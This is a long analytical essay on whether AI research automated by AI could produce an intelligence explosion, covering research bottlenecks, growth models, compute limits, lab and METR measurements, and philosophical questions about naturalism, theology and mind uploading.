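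Defenders reply that the slow tenth could shrink. One of Harris's readers noted that the inputs to AI can replace one another. If data run short, developers can write algorithms that need less, or use computing power to generate more data. Another reader argued that intelligent search finds ways around bottlenecks, and that anyone reasoning from bottlenecks would have predicted that no program could become superhuman at chess. A machine might also choose its experiments better and so need fewer. If it halved the waiting, the maximum gain would double to a factor of twenty.

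This reply is strong for software and weaker for factories, which take years to build. But even if bottlenecks limited the speedup to tenfold, growth could still be fast enough that most people would call it an explosion. If a capacity that now doubles every two years began to double ten times as fast, it would grow a hundredfold in about 16 months instead of 13 years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of change far faster than human institutions are designed for, and a tenfold speedup would be enough to produce it. The bottleneck argument does rule out Bostrom's fastest scenarios, which take minutes or days, unless machines can improve enormously by software alone.

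### Harder ideas and more researchers

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. The careless fish near the surface are easy to catch, but each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

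Chips are the most important example for AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Moore's law continued for so long only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

Paul Allen, the cofounder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves had already described a mechanism for this in their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They called it the complexity brake, meaning that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. They thought that software for a singularity required a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and so would take a very long time. AI Impacts judged, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, that the article gave too little evidence to show whether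 progress would be too slow to produce human-level AI by 2045. The brake may be real, but developers have since made much of that progress without the understanding Allen and Greaves considered necessary.

Thorstad admits that machines would be better than humans at mastering large bodies of knowledge, and the need to do this is one reason human research slows down. But he argues that the rest of the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, because researchers, whether human or machine, solve the easier ones first.

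Thorstad also uses the eighteenfold rise in the effort behind Moore's law against Bostrom's example curve, which assumes steady doubling under constant effort. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. That conclusion depends on counting doublings rather than added transistors. At one doubling every two years, a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971. It took 18 times the effort, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes much the same complaint about Bloom and colleagues, saying that it is odd to be surprised that going from 32 million times the original density to 64 million takes more people than the first doubling did.

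Thorstad's criticism therefore depends on his other claim, that ability grows much more slowly than hardware. If each doubling of transistors adds about the same amount of intelligence, each unit of intelligence came to require 18 times as much research effort.

The most important reply is that although ideas get harder to find, the number of researchers can grow faster. Suppose the effort needed to design a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, as Naam has assumed in arguing against an explosion, and a human team builds a machine twice as intelligent as the whole team. If one machine designs each successor in the time the humans took, the gains shrink and intelligence never exceeds four times the team's. But if two machines of the first generation work together, then four of the second, then eight of the third, and their efforts add up, intelligence doubles with each generation.

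| Generation | One machine at a time | Twice as many machines each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 10 | almost 4 | 1,024 |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both columns, but the supply of researchers differs. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, while a company can copy a trained machine as soon as it has a computer to run it on.

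The history of chips suggests how strong this effect could be. The research effort needed for a doubling rose 18-fold over more than twenty doublings. If the researchers had been programs, the same number of chips could have run 18 times as many of them after just over four doublings of computing power, so the supply of researchers would have grown far faster than the need for them.

Sevilla makes this argument with economic models. He says that even models in which innovation has strongly diminishing returns predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most economically useful work and the proceeds can pay for more AI workers. Thorstad answered that diminishing returns were only one of his five reasons, that he was writing about a technological singularity rather than an economic one, and that most economists are sceptical of the economic kind. Another commenter saw no real distinction between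 the two kinds, arguing that new technology is the main cause of long-run growth.

Part of this dispute is about how much growth counts as explosive. Harris distinguishes AI that can do most useful work from AI that can overpower all of humanity, and thinks arguments about the economy support only the former. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a standard in between, an economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade, or about 26% a year. Thorstad's reasons count heavily against growth that keeps accelerating through many powers of ten, but much less against growth that meets Cotton-Barratt's standard and then levels off.

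The argument that machine researchers could speed up discovery holds only under certain conditions. Eighteen researchers do not make discoveries eighteen times as fast as one, because they duplicate work and wait for the same equipment. Copies of a machine researcher also need chips and electricity, which people still have to produce. If people must do even a tenth of the research themselves, their share of the work limits the overall pace, whether machines are added or made faster.

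## Whether AI research by AI speeds itself up

Suppose that each generation of AI systems designs the next one and makes it 10% better. After 73 generations, the newest systems are more than a thousand times as good as the first ones. If every generation takes a year, this takes 73 years. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all 73 fit within ten years. The first tenfold gain then takes more than nine years, and the remaining hundredfold gain takes less than nine months. But if each generation takes 10% longer than the one before, because the easy improvements have run out, the same 73 generations take more than 10,000 years.

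The gains themselves may also shrink. If they halve each time, the total stays below 22%, however quickly the generations follow one another.

Defenders of an intelligence explosion and sceptics such as Thorstad can agree that machines will help build better machines, but they disagree about whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Ideas get harder to find, but better machines also add to the number of researchers looking for them. A standard model in growth economics combines both effects in one equation.

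### One equation and one ratio

Let A be the quality of AI software, in the sense of efficiency. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally capable system. The model is:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

- R is the research input, meaning all the effort that goes into improving the software.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the speed. If λ is 0.5, it brings only 41% more, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
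- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, they never do. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same effort produces.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

If a fixed staff of people does the research, R stays the same while A^(−β) falls, so the growth rate of A falls. If AI systems instead do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, every doubling of A doubles the number of AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

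Growth therefore accelerates and follows a hyperbolic curve if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

The table shows what different values of r would mean if λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

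| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.6 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 2 | 2.5 months | 5.2 years |

An r slightly above 1 produces modest acceleration. If r is 1.25, ten doublings take three quarters of the time they would at a constant rate. Whether people would call this an explosion also depends on how fast progress is when machines take over the research and how far the software is from the best possible.

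Davidson and Houlden, who take the possibility of a software explosion seriously, combined these quantities in a 2025 paper for Forethought, a research organisation. They considered values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 and assumed that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast. They guessed that there was about a 60% chance of the resulting burst fitting more than three years of ordinary AI progress into one year, but only about a 20% chance of it fitting in more than ten years' worth.

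### What past research suggests about r

No laboratory has handed all its research to machines, so economists and AI researchers estimate r from periods when people did the work. In the model, if research input grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input therefore gives a rough estimate of r.

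In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI used several versions of this method on different kinds of software. They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition, both with considerable uncertainty. Davidson and Houlden relied heavily on this work. These estimates can't show whether AI research would speed itself up, because they fall on both sides of 1 and because neither chess programs nor image classifiers do research.

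*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a similar estimate from figures for AI laboratories. The steps are simple enough to check:

1. Computing power for research grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, which is about 3.7-fold every year.
2. Research labour grew at about 0.85, or 2.3-fold.
3. Computing power gets a weight of about two thirds and labour one third, so research input as a whole grew at about 1.15.
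4. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, or threefold.
5. So r is about 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

This is so close to 1 that a modest error in any of the inputs could change the answer. If software efficiency grew fourfold a year, r would be 1.2, and if it only doubled, r would be 0.6. This growth is hard to measure because some of what looks like better software may come from better training data, which companies can buy without discovering anything about algorithms.

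The estimate may also be too low, because it counts how many AI researchers the chips can run, but better software also makes each of them more capable. A thousand copies of a system that can plan an experiment are more useful than two thousand copies of one that can't. If each doubling of A more than doubles the useful research the machines do, growth can accelerate even when the r in step 5 is below 1.

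The model itself may also fail when growth is very fast. Economists developed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, both might grow a thousandfold within a few years. Nobody has tested the equation at such rates, and λ and β might not stay constant.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers learn which ideas work by training models, which takes computing power. If the number of AI researchers grows while the number of chips stays the same, they will come up with ideas faster than they can test them.

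With the weights in the estimate above, research input is K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is computing power for experiments and L is labour. If machines multiply L by 1,000 and K does not change, research input rises only tenfold. In the growth equation, R then rises as A^(1/3) instead of A, so growth accelerates only if r is above 3. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes that this bottleneck makes the effective returns about three times smaller, which puts them well below 1 (about 0.3 if r is 0.96). More capable AI researchers could still cause an explosion, but only if each doubling of A made the machines' total research labour more than eight times as large.

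Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by its own description, counts the compute bottleneck among the strongest objections to an explosion that uses no additional hardware. The strength of the objection depends on how well labour can replace chips. Perhaps researchers with plenty of time to think can choose better experiments, run smaller ones, or recognise ideas that will fail before testing them. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

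The table shows how much research input rises when labour grows and chips stay the same, if both inputs start out equally important.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2/3 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unless labour cannot replace chips at all, a tenfold increase in labour has fairly similar effects whether it replaces them easily or poorly. The effects differ enormously after a thousandfold increase. A laboratory could therefore get a lot of help from its first AI researchers but little more from adding others.

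*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries in those years. If chips and people can replace each other, companies should have shifted strongly toward chips. In the baseline analysis they did, giving a σ of 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

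But Whitfill and Wu also tried a version that counted only the experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest current models. These models grew so fast that a company with ten times as many chips could not run ten times as many of these experiments. In this version σ was −0.10, which is effectively zero, and a shortage of chips would stop an explosion driven by software alone. The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. They often can, since laboratories routinely test ideas on small models first, but some improvements work only at large scale.

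Defenders answer the pessimistic version by imagining a laboratory with all of today's researchers but, instead of chips, one man with an abacus. If σ were 2/3 and both inputs were equally important, the formula would imply that even unlimited computing power could speed up the laboratory's work no more than fourfold. That is absurd, because nobody could train a modern AI system on an abacus. A formula with constant σ therefore can't hold over such a huge range, so it's risky to use one to set a permanent limit on what AI researchers could achieve. But we can't infer from this how much they could achieve with the chips that laboratories have now.

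An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 suggests that chips are scarce. The company restricted work on its newest class of models, called Astra, for security reasons. *Research acceleration* (2026), a report OpenAI released in September, says that the computing power its researchers used for one kind of training on Astra models fell by 59% in a week, but that increased use on other models offset about 85% of the fall. The researchers evidently had plenty of other work waiting for chips, as we would expect if computing power limits research. This doesn't show how well more or better researchers could make up for having less computing power.

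Estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work for overall AI progress to double vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 times, and puts the figure implied by a model from the AI Futures Project at about 8 times. Anthropic's estimate was roughly 40 times, about ten times the uplift it had observed, which Redwood Research finds far too high. If progress rises as a fixed power of research labour, these figures imply powers of 0.43, 0.33 and 0.19. The lower the power, the less a large number of AI researchers can contribute without more chips.

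### What the laboratories measure

The leading AI companies now publish figures on AI research done by machines, which nobody could observe for most of the history of this debate. OpenAI reported in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Until June, its AI agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

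In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed with newer figures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) sets some of them beside figures from Anthropic:

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tasks of two to four human hours that agents finish unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI: the same for tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
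| Anthropic: share of AI research and development that Claude leads | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

The changes are large for such a short time, but OpenAI counts only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The average also combines very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models.

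Anthropic's measure covers a wider range of work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes it as one of three measures that would let the public follow how far AI is building its own successors. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it completes most of it from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. Weighting tasks by how long people spend on them is sensible, but the measure depends partly on Claude's own ratings.

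Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May, and that engineers produced about eight times as much code as in 2024. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's research went eight times as fast, because AI code can be longer than a person's code for the same purpose, and some of it does jobs that nobody would have thought worth doing by hand.

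A survey of 101 OpenAI researchers provides better evidence. The median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. This suggests that the agents are very useful, though the choice was hypothetical and nobody had to give up any staff. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor. That would be an important change if it continues, because choosing good ideas is the part of research that agents have been slowest to take over. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents produced, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed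 at least one human intervention.

Models also show weak judgment in tests run outside the laboratories. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI and had the results graded by hand. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

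This last fault matters more for an intelligence explosion than for ordinary office work, where a person can reject a poor report. If machines do all the research, they also have to decide which results to build on, and a machine that overrates its own ideas will waste scarce computing power on bad ones. Hong's results and OpenAI's can both be right, because a system can finish nearly half of the well-defined tasks researchers choose for it and still do poorly when it has to decide what a good result would be.

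### Whether progress has become faster

A laboratory could automate much of its work without getting better results sooner, so it also matters whether the models themselves are improving faster. The most thorough attempt to find out is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which also measured the length of tasks AI systems can complete, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

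METR measured Anthropic's progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

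METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli assumes that the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both then doubles the speed, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong reason to buy more chips for them, and some of the faster progress then comes from the chips. By Tadepalli's calculation, less than half of the acceleration is due to AI.

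This is partly a disagreement about how to assign credit, since AI may be why the chips were worth buying. But Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for judging whether an explosion could happen in software alone, because a speedup that depends on extra chips will end when a company can't get more of them.

Other readers of METR's assessment were more impressed by where the trend might lead. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. For example, if Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress in one year, and each further two years' worth takes half as long as the last, then all the remaining steps, though infinite in number, take one more year in total, as in a speed explosion.

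Cotra calls this extrapolation naive. It assumes that the acceleration will repeat itself, which is the point in dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence that companies are not about to hit a limit. But as the table for σ showed, a chip shortage may be hardly noticeable at first and still become severe later.

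Epoch AI examined a wider set of data and found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The change apparently came around the time in 2024 when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI also tried fitting hyperbolic curves, but two straight lines fitted best, one for the earlier models and a steeper one for the later ones. On Epoch AI's own index, the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning.

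That pattern looks more like the effect of one important invention than like a self-reinforcing process, which should make the line steeper over time. It doesn't refute METR's result, which concerns one company over a more recent period, when agents did much more of the work. But the index can't settle the question. Its points have no fixed relation to software efficiency, so a straight line on the index could correspond to efficiency growing faster or slower in percentage terms. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear right answers, which companies can train models to do especially well.

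Companies have also begun to publish their models' loss after pretraining, the first stage of training. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record in December, after OpenAI had published its own. Companies cannot improve this measure by training models on tasks like those in the benchmarks, because that training happens in a later stage. Because loss is measured before that stage, it also misses everything models learn there, including most of their skill at research.

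### What would show that r is above 1

The ratio r is above 1 if, once machines do the research, their improvements come faster than the problems get harder. A rising share of automated work doesn't prove this, because the share measures only how much of the research machines do now.

Suppose Claude did its 26% of Anthropic's research and development instantly and at no cost. People would still have to do the other 74%, so the work would go at most 1.35 times as fast, not counting any help Claude gave them. This limit rises with Claude's share, so progress would speed up greatly as the share grew, even if r were far below 1. Once the share reaches 100%, though, only better software or more chips can add to the research input.

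A laboratory with an r of 0.5 could therefore see what looks like the start of an explosion before progress slows to its old pace. If its software doubles in efficiency once a year, and full automation suddenly makes this eight times as fast, the next doubling takes six weeks. If λ is again 0.5, each later doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. The first six doublings, a 64-fold improvement, take about 25 months instead of six years, and the seventh takes a full year again.

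This burst would be hard to distinguish from a real explosion in its early months, and it might matter almost as much to the rest of the world. But Chalmers's argument requires gains to continue until machines far surpass humans, and a single burst might or might not take them that far.

The decisive evidence that r is above 1 would be each doubling of software efficiency taking less time than the last while the computing power for research, the number of human researchers and the share of the work done by machines stay the same. Confirming that AI alone had doubled the speed of progress would not be enough. A good measure of efficiency would be the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability, provided that the test covers research as well as text prediction.

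One or two quicker doublings would not be enough to show that r is above 1. With r at 1.25 and λ at 0.5, each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, which is less than the likely error in measuring it, and the doubling time would take ten doublings to halve. If r were 2 and λ the same, each doubling would take 16% less time, and the doubling time would halve after four. If doublings kept taking longer under the same conditions, that would be good evidence that r is below 1.

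No company is likely to freeze its computing power for years while its rivals expand theirs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests smaller tests instead. A laboratory could randomly assign comparable teams different computing budgets and compare their progress. If teams with a tenth of the chips make nearly as much progress as the others, a shortage of chips matters much less than the pessimistic estimates imply. Researchers could also measure how much of the recent efficiency gains came from better data, and whether improvements that work on small models still work on large ones.

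Until someone runs such tests, the evidence is compatible with values of r above or below 1. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, reaches a similar judgment and adds that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. If r is well above 1, the doublings that would prove it might take only months, leaving little time to respond.

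## Whether naturalism allows, predicts or excludes a singularity

Naturalism allows a singularity but does not predict one, and it conflicts only with some of the hopes that people attach to the idea. Nobody can work out r from a view about souls, so a naturalist and a theist with the same data on AI research should give the same estimate of it. Yet people on both sides of the debate appeal to naturalism. Muehlhauser thought that his scientific worldview already implied an intelligence explosion, while Diane Proudfoot thinks that some believers in a singularity have returned to the supernatural.

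### What naturalism contributes

Naturalism neither implies an intelligence explosion nor rules one out. It could be true of two universes, both without gods, souls or miracles, in which people build machines that design better machines. If each doubling of the machines' ability took 16% less time than the last in one universe and 16% more in the other, only the first would have an intelligence explosion.

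It does remove one possible barrier. An argument from naturalism to a singularity needs at least these steps:

1. Natural processes alone produce human intelligence.
2. Engineers can make other materials do the same work.
3. They can extend their method beyond the human level.
4. Improvements compound, so that each one brings the next sooner, until machines are far beyond humans.
5. So a singularity is possible.

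Naturalism supplies only step 1. Step 2 combines substrate independence, at least for abilities, with a claim about what engineers can do. Without substrate independence, people would have to work with living tissue, which Chalmers expects to be too slow to take an intelligence explosion very far. Step 4 is about research productivity, on which the evidence is mixed.

Even if human intelligence depends on a soul, machines might still be intelligent. Chalmers argues that if a nonphysical process helps to run the brain, engineers might still be able to emulate or create it. Turing made a similar argument in theological terms in 1950. Believers hold that parents produce children's bodies and God gives those bodies souls, so he argued that they should not assume God would refuse a soul to a machine. A dualist who wants to rule out intelligent machines has to claim both that intelligence needs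 a soul and that no machine can have one.

Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that intelligence depends on a soul engineers can't supply. If it doesn't, she gives a 95% chance that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves and, if they do, a 20% chance that improvements will compound. Her probability for a singularity is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.2, or 9.5%. Becoming a convinced naturalist would double this to 19%. Learning for certain that improvements compound would instead raise it to 47.5%, even if she remained undecided about the soul. Most people in this debate are already naturalists, so they must disagree about the other steps.

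### Who accepts what

People who agree about the mind often disagree about the singularity. Chalmers rejects physicalism and defends the argument for a singularity, while Jay Richards, a Christian professor of business featured in Mind Matters, rejects both physicalism and the singularity. Dennett and Pigliucci are naturalists who also reject the singularity. Religious transhumanists combine a faith with the hope that technology will free people from biological limits such as ageing.

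| | Defends the case for a singularity | Rejects it or does not expect one |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the mind is wholly physical | Muehlhauser | Dennett, Pigliucci |
| Thinks it is not | Chalmers, some religious transhumanists | Richards |

All four positions are consistent with naturalism. Dennett agreed that people could build a conscious machine in principle, but didn't expect them to. Pigliucci suspects that a mind depends on what it is made of, which a physicalist can believe.

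Chalmers thinks that consciousness is nonphysical and that machines could have it. Some people expect anyone who holds the first view to doubt the second, but he answers that whether consciousness is identical to a physical process is a separate question from which physical processes it accompanies. Many philosophers could hold both views, since 32.1% of those who answered in 2020 accepted or leaned toward non-physicalism, according to PhilPeople.

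Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, reports a 2007 survey of members of the World Transhumanist Association. About two thirds were atheists, agnostics or other non-theists, and a quarter called themselves religious in some sense, including 8% who were Christian and 4% Buddhist. But 93% expected human progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention, so many of the religious members must have agreed.

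The survey doesn't show how many people belong in the lower left box of the table, because transhumanists don't necessarily expect a singularity and religious people can accept physicalism. Mormons, for example, believe that God has a body of flesh and bone and is subject to natural laws, so a Mormon transhumanist could believe in God and still think everything is physical.

Richards concedes that materialists have reason to worry about machines taking over, but he believes humans are "material–spiritual hybrids". He argues that each of us directly experiences being a free agent, so we already know we are more than machines, and that machines won't replace us because they are not what we are. He adds that humans have created all technology, and he attributes this to their being made in the image of a creative God.

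Even if Richards is right about free will, his conclusion doesn't follow. A machine could replace a chip designer without being the same kind of thing, just as cars replaced horses. If he said that invention requires a spiritual element, he would have to explain the inventions and proofs that machines now produce with little human guidance. His point about the history of technology described the past well, but it doesn't show what machines can't do.

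### What a failure would show

Whether a failure to build such machines should make naturalists doubt naturalism depends on what goes wrong. If machines reached the human level and then improved more and more slowly, that would be evidence against compounding returns but hardly any against naturalism, because naturalists already have many ways to explain such a slowdown.

A brain emulation that failed for no apparent reason would be much more troubling for naturalism. If scientists simulated every known process in a brain, checked each part against living tissue, and found that the whole showed no intelligence, they would have a result that someone who believes a soul moves the brain would have predicted.

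The table compares the two failures for a person who starts out 90% confident in naturalism and 10% confident that a soul moves the brain. The probabilities are illustrative.

| What happens | Probability if naturalism is true | Probability if a soul moves the brain | Her confidence in naturalism afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intelligence explosion | 80% | 95% | 88% |
| An accurate emulation shows no intelligence | 5% | 90% | 33% |

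Even after the second failure, a naturalist could reasonably look for a missing natural process first. Penrose already thinks there is one. But if researchers searched for centuries and found nothing, naturalism about the mind would become harder to defend.

AI's successes can also be evidence about naturalism. In 1637 René Descartes predicted that no machine would ever be able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, and he took people's ability to do so as a sign that they have rational souls. Chatbots can now do this, so one ability that Descartes thought required a soul doesn't require one. This doesn't refute belief in souls, since a believer can still say that souls are responsible for consciousness.

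### Gods made by engineers

Proudfoot accuses Kurzweil, Bostrom, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler of "technological supernaturalism". She thinks they repeat religious promises in technical language. Moravec imagines the whole universe becoming a single thinking entity, and superintelligent machines bringing back the dead by simulating them. Tipler expects an infinitely powerful computer to emerge at the end of the universe. He calls it God and thinks it will resurrect us because it loves us. Proudfoot objects that Tipler treats a being unimaginably different from us as if it were a kind person. This is a good objection, because a being's great intelligence doesn't imply that it would love us.

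Oppy's definition of naturalism allows thinking machines, however intelligent, because power alone doesn't make a being supernatural. Only worshipping such a machine would conflict with the definition.

Bostrom has argued that we may be living in a computer simulation run by an advanced civilisation. In a passage that Hughes quotes, Bostrom says the simulators would be finite natural beings, subject to the laws of nature at their own level of reality. They could still suspend the laws we observe, and might even give us an afterlife. Hughes concludes that naturalistic assumptions can lead to "a kind of naturalistic God". This uses "natural" in a very broad sense, since scientists inside the simulation might have no way to study the laws that govern the simulators.

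The philosopher Eric Steinhart thinks that what counts as natural should be able to expand. In *Naturalism* (2019), he criticises what he calls dogmatic naturalists, who decide in advance what nature contains. If they define nature as our physical universe, for example, they must reject any scientific theory that posits other universes. Progressive naturalists, as he calls his own side, treat naturalism as a research programme that makes theories more precise and mathematical. For them, naturalness is a property of theories, comes in degrees and doesn't depend on truth. Even a goddess would be natural to the degree that the theory defining her is mathematical.

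By this standard, Tipler's God is highly natural, because Tipler defines it precisely enough to test. He predicted a Higgs boson mass of about 220 GeV, give or take 20, but physicists measured about 125. His theory also requires the Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding, to be below 45 kilometers per second per megaparsec, but it is about 70. Steinhart concludes that the theory is false. He applies the same approach to immaterial minds, which he would accept if someone could define them formally. Since nobody has, he considers mind-body dualism "almost certainly false".

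In an earlier paper, *The Singularity: Beyond Philosophy of Mind* (2012), Steinhart used recursive self-improvement to explain the origin of gods. An old objection to the argument that God designed the universe is that God would need a designer too. Steinhart accepts this and supposes that each designer was less perfect than the one it designed, back to a very simple first god. He describes these gods as "just big computers", and the sequence resembles Good's series of machines, with each god designing a better god and a better universe. He calls the theory atheistic because every god has a superior, just as every number has a larger one, so no god is supreme.

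Steinhart shows that someone can believe in godlike successors without believing in anything supernatural. But his standard makes it too easy for a theory to count as natural. Astrologers calculate horoscopes with exact formulas, but that doesn't make astrology part of a scientific picture of the world. Steinhart can answer that astrology, like Tipler's theology, is precise and false, but then calling a theory natural gives us hardly any reason to believe it.

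Steinhart also suggests that if the singularity doesn't happen in our universe, believers can say that our universe is too primitive and that the singularity will happen in one of its descendants. He admits that this is extremely speculative. This reply also makes the claim useless as a forecast, because nothing we could observe in our universe would count against it.

### Which copy is you?

Mind uploading means copying the organisation of a brain into a computer in the hope that the person continues there. An intelligence explosion doesn't require the person to continue, because an upload of a computer scientist could design better machines whether or not it was the same person. But Kurzweil promises that we ourselves will take part in the singularity, and whether he is right depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

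Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, quotes Kurzweil as saying that he is "principally a pattern that persists in time". The trouble with this view is that a computer can run the same pattern twice. Suppose that a scan destroys your brain and technicians start two copies, A and B:

1. Anyone who has your pattern is you.
2. A and B both have your pattern.
3. So you are A, and you are B.
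4. If you are A and you are B, then A is B.
5. But A and B are two people. A can learn French while B sleeps, and the technicians can delete B and keep A.
6. So having your pattern is not enough to be you.

Kurzweil could add that you survive only if there is exactly one copy. Whether A is you might then depend on whether someone on another continent has started B, even though this makes no difference to A's thoughts or memories. Proudfoot also denies that being the only copy would help. The technicians could have started B instead of A, and B would have had an equally good claim to be you. She argues that if A is a mere copy when B exists, it is still a mere copy when B doesn't.

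The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, in a reply to Proudfoot, called this kind of reasoning "analytic nitpicking". He says personal identity is a vague and fluid notion, so we shouldn't expect it to obey the rules of logical identity. Almost every atom in his body and almost everything he knows and feels have changed since his birth. He is still the same person only because the rough outline of his body and personality has continued without a break. A simulation of a dead person would lack this continuity, as well as the person's body and surroundings. So Heylighen rejects digital resurrection too, but he thinks a person could survive having their biological parts gradually replaced by electronic ones, if they could still sense and act on the world.

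He is right that identity over time can be vague, just as nobody can say exactly when a girl becomes a woman. But A and B are clearly two people, so vagueness doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. His point about continuity is more helpful, because it gives a reason to treat gradual replacement differently from copying.

Chalmers argues that a person could survive brain replacement, using the same kind of surgery as in his argument about consciousness. If surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month for 100 months, no single step seems to kill him, so he seems to survive the whole process. If they did the same work in hours or seconds, it is hard to say what speed would kill him. So perhaps Dave would also survive if they replaced his whole brain at once.

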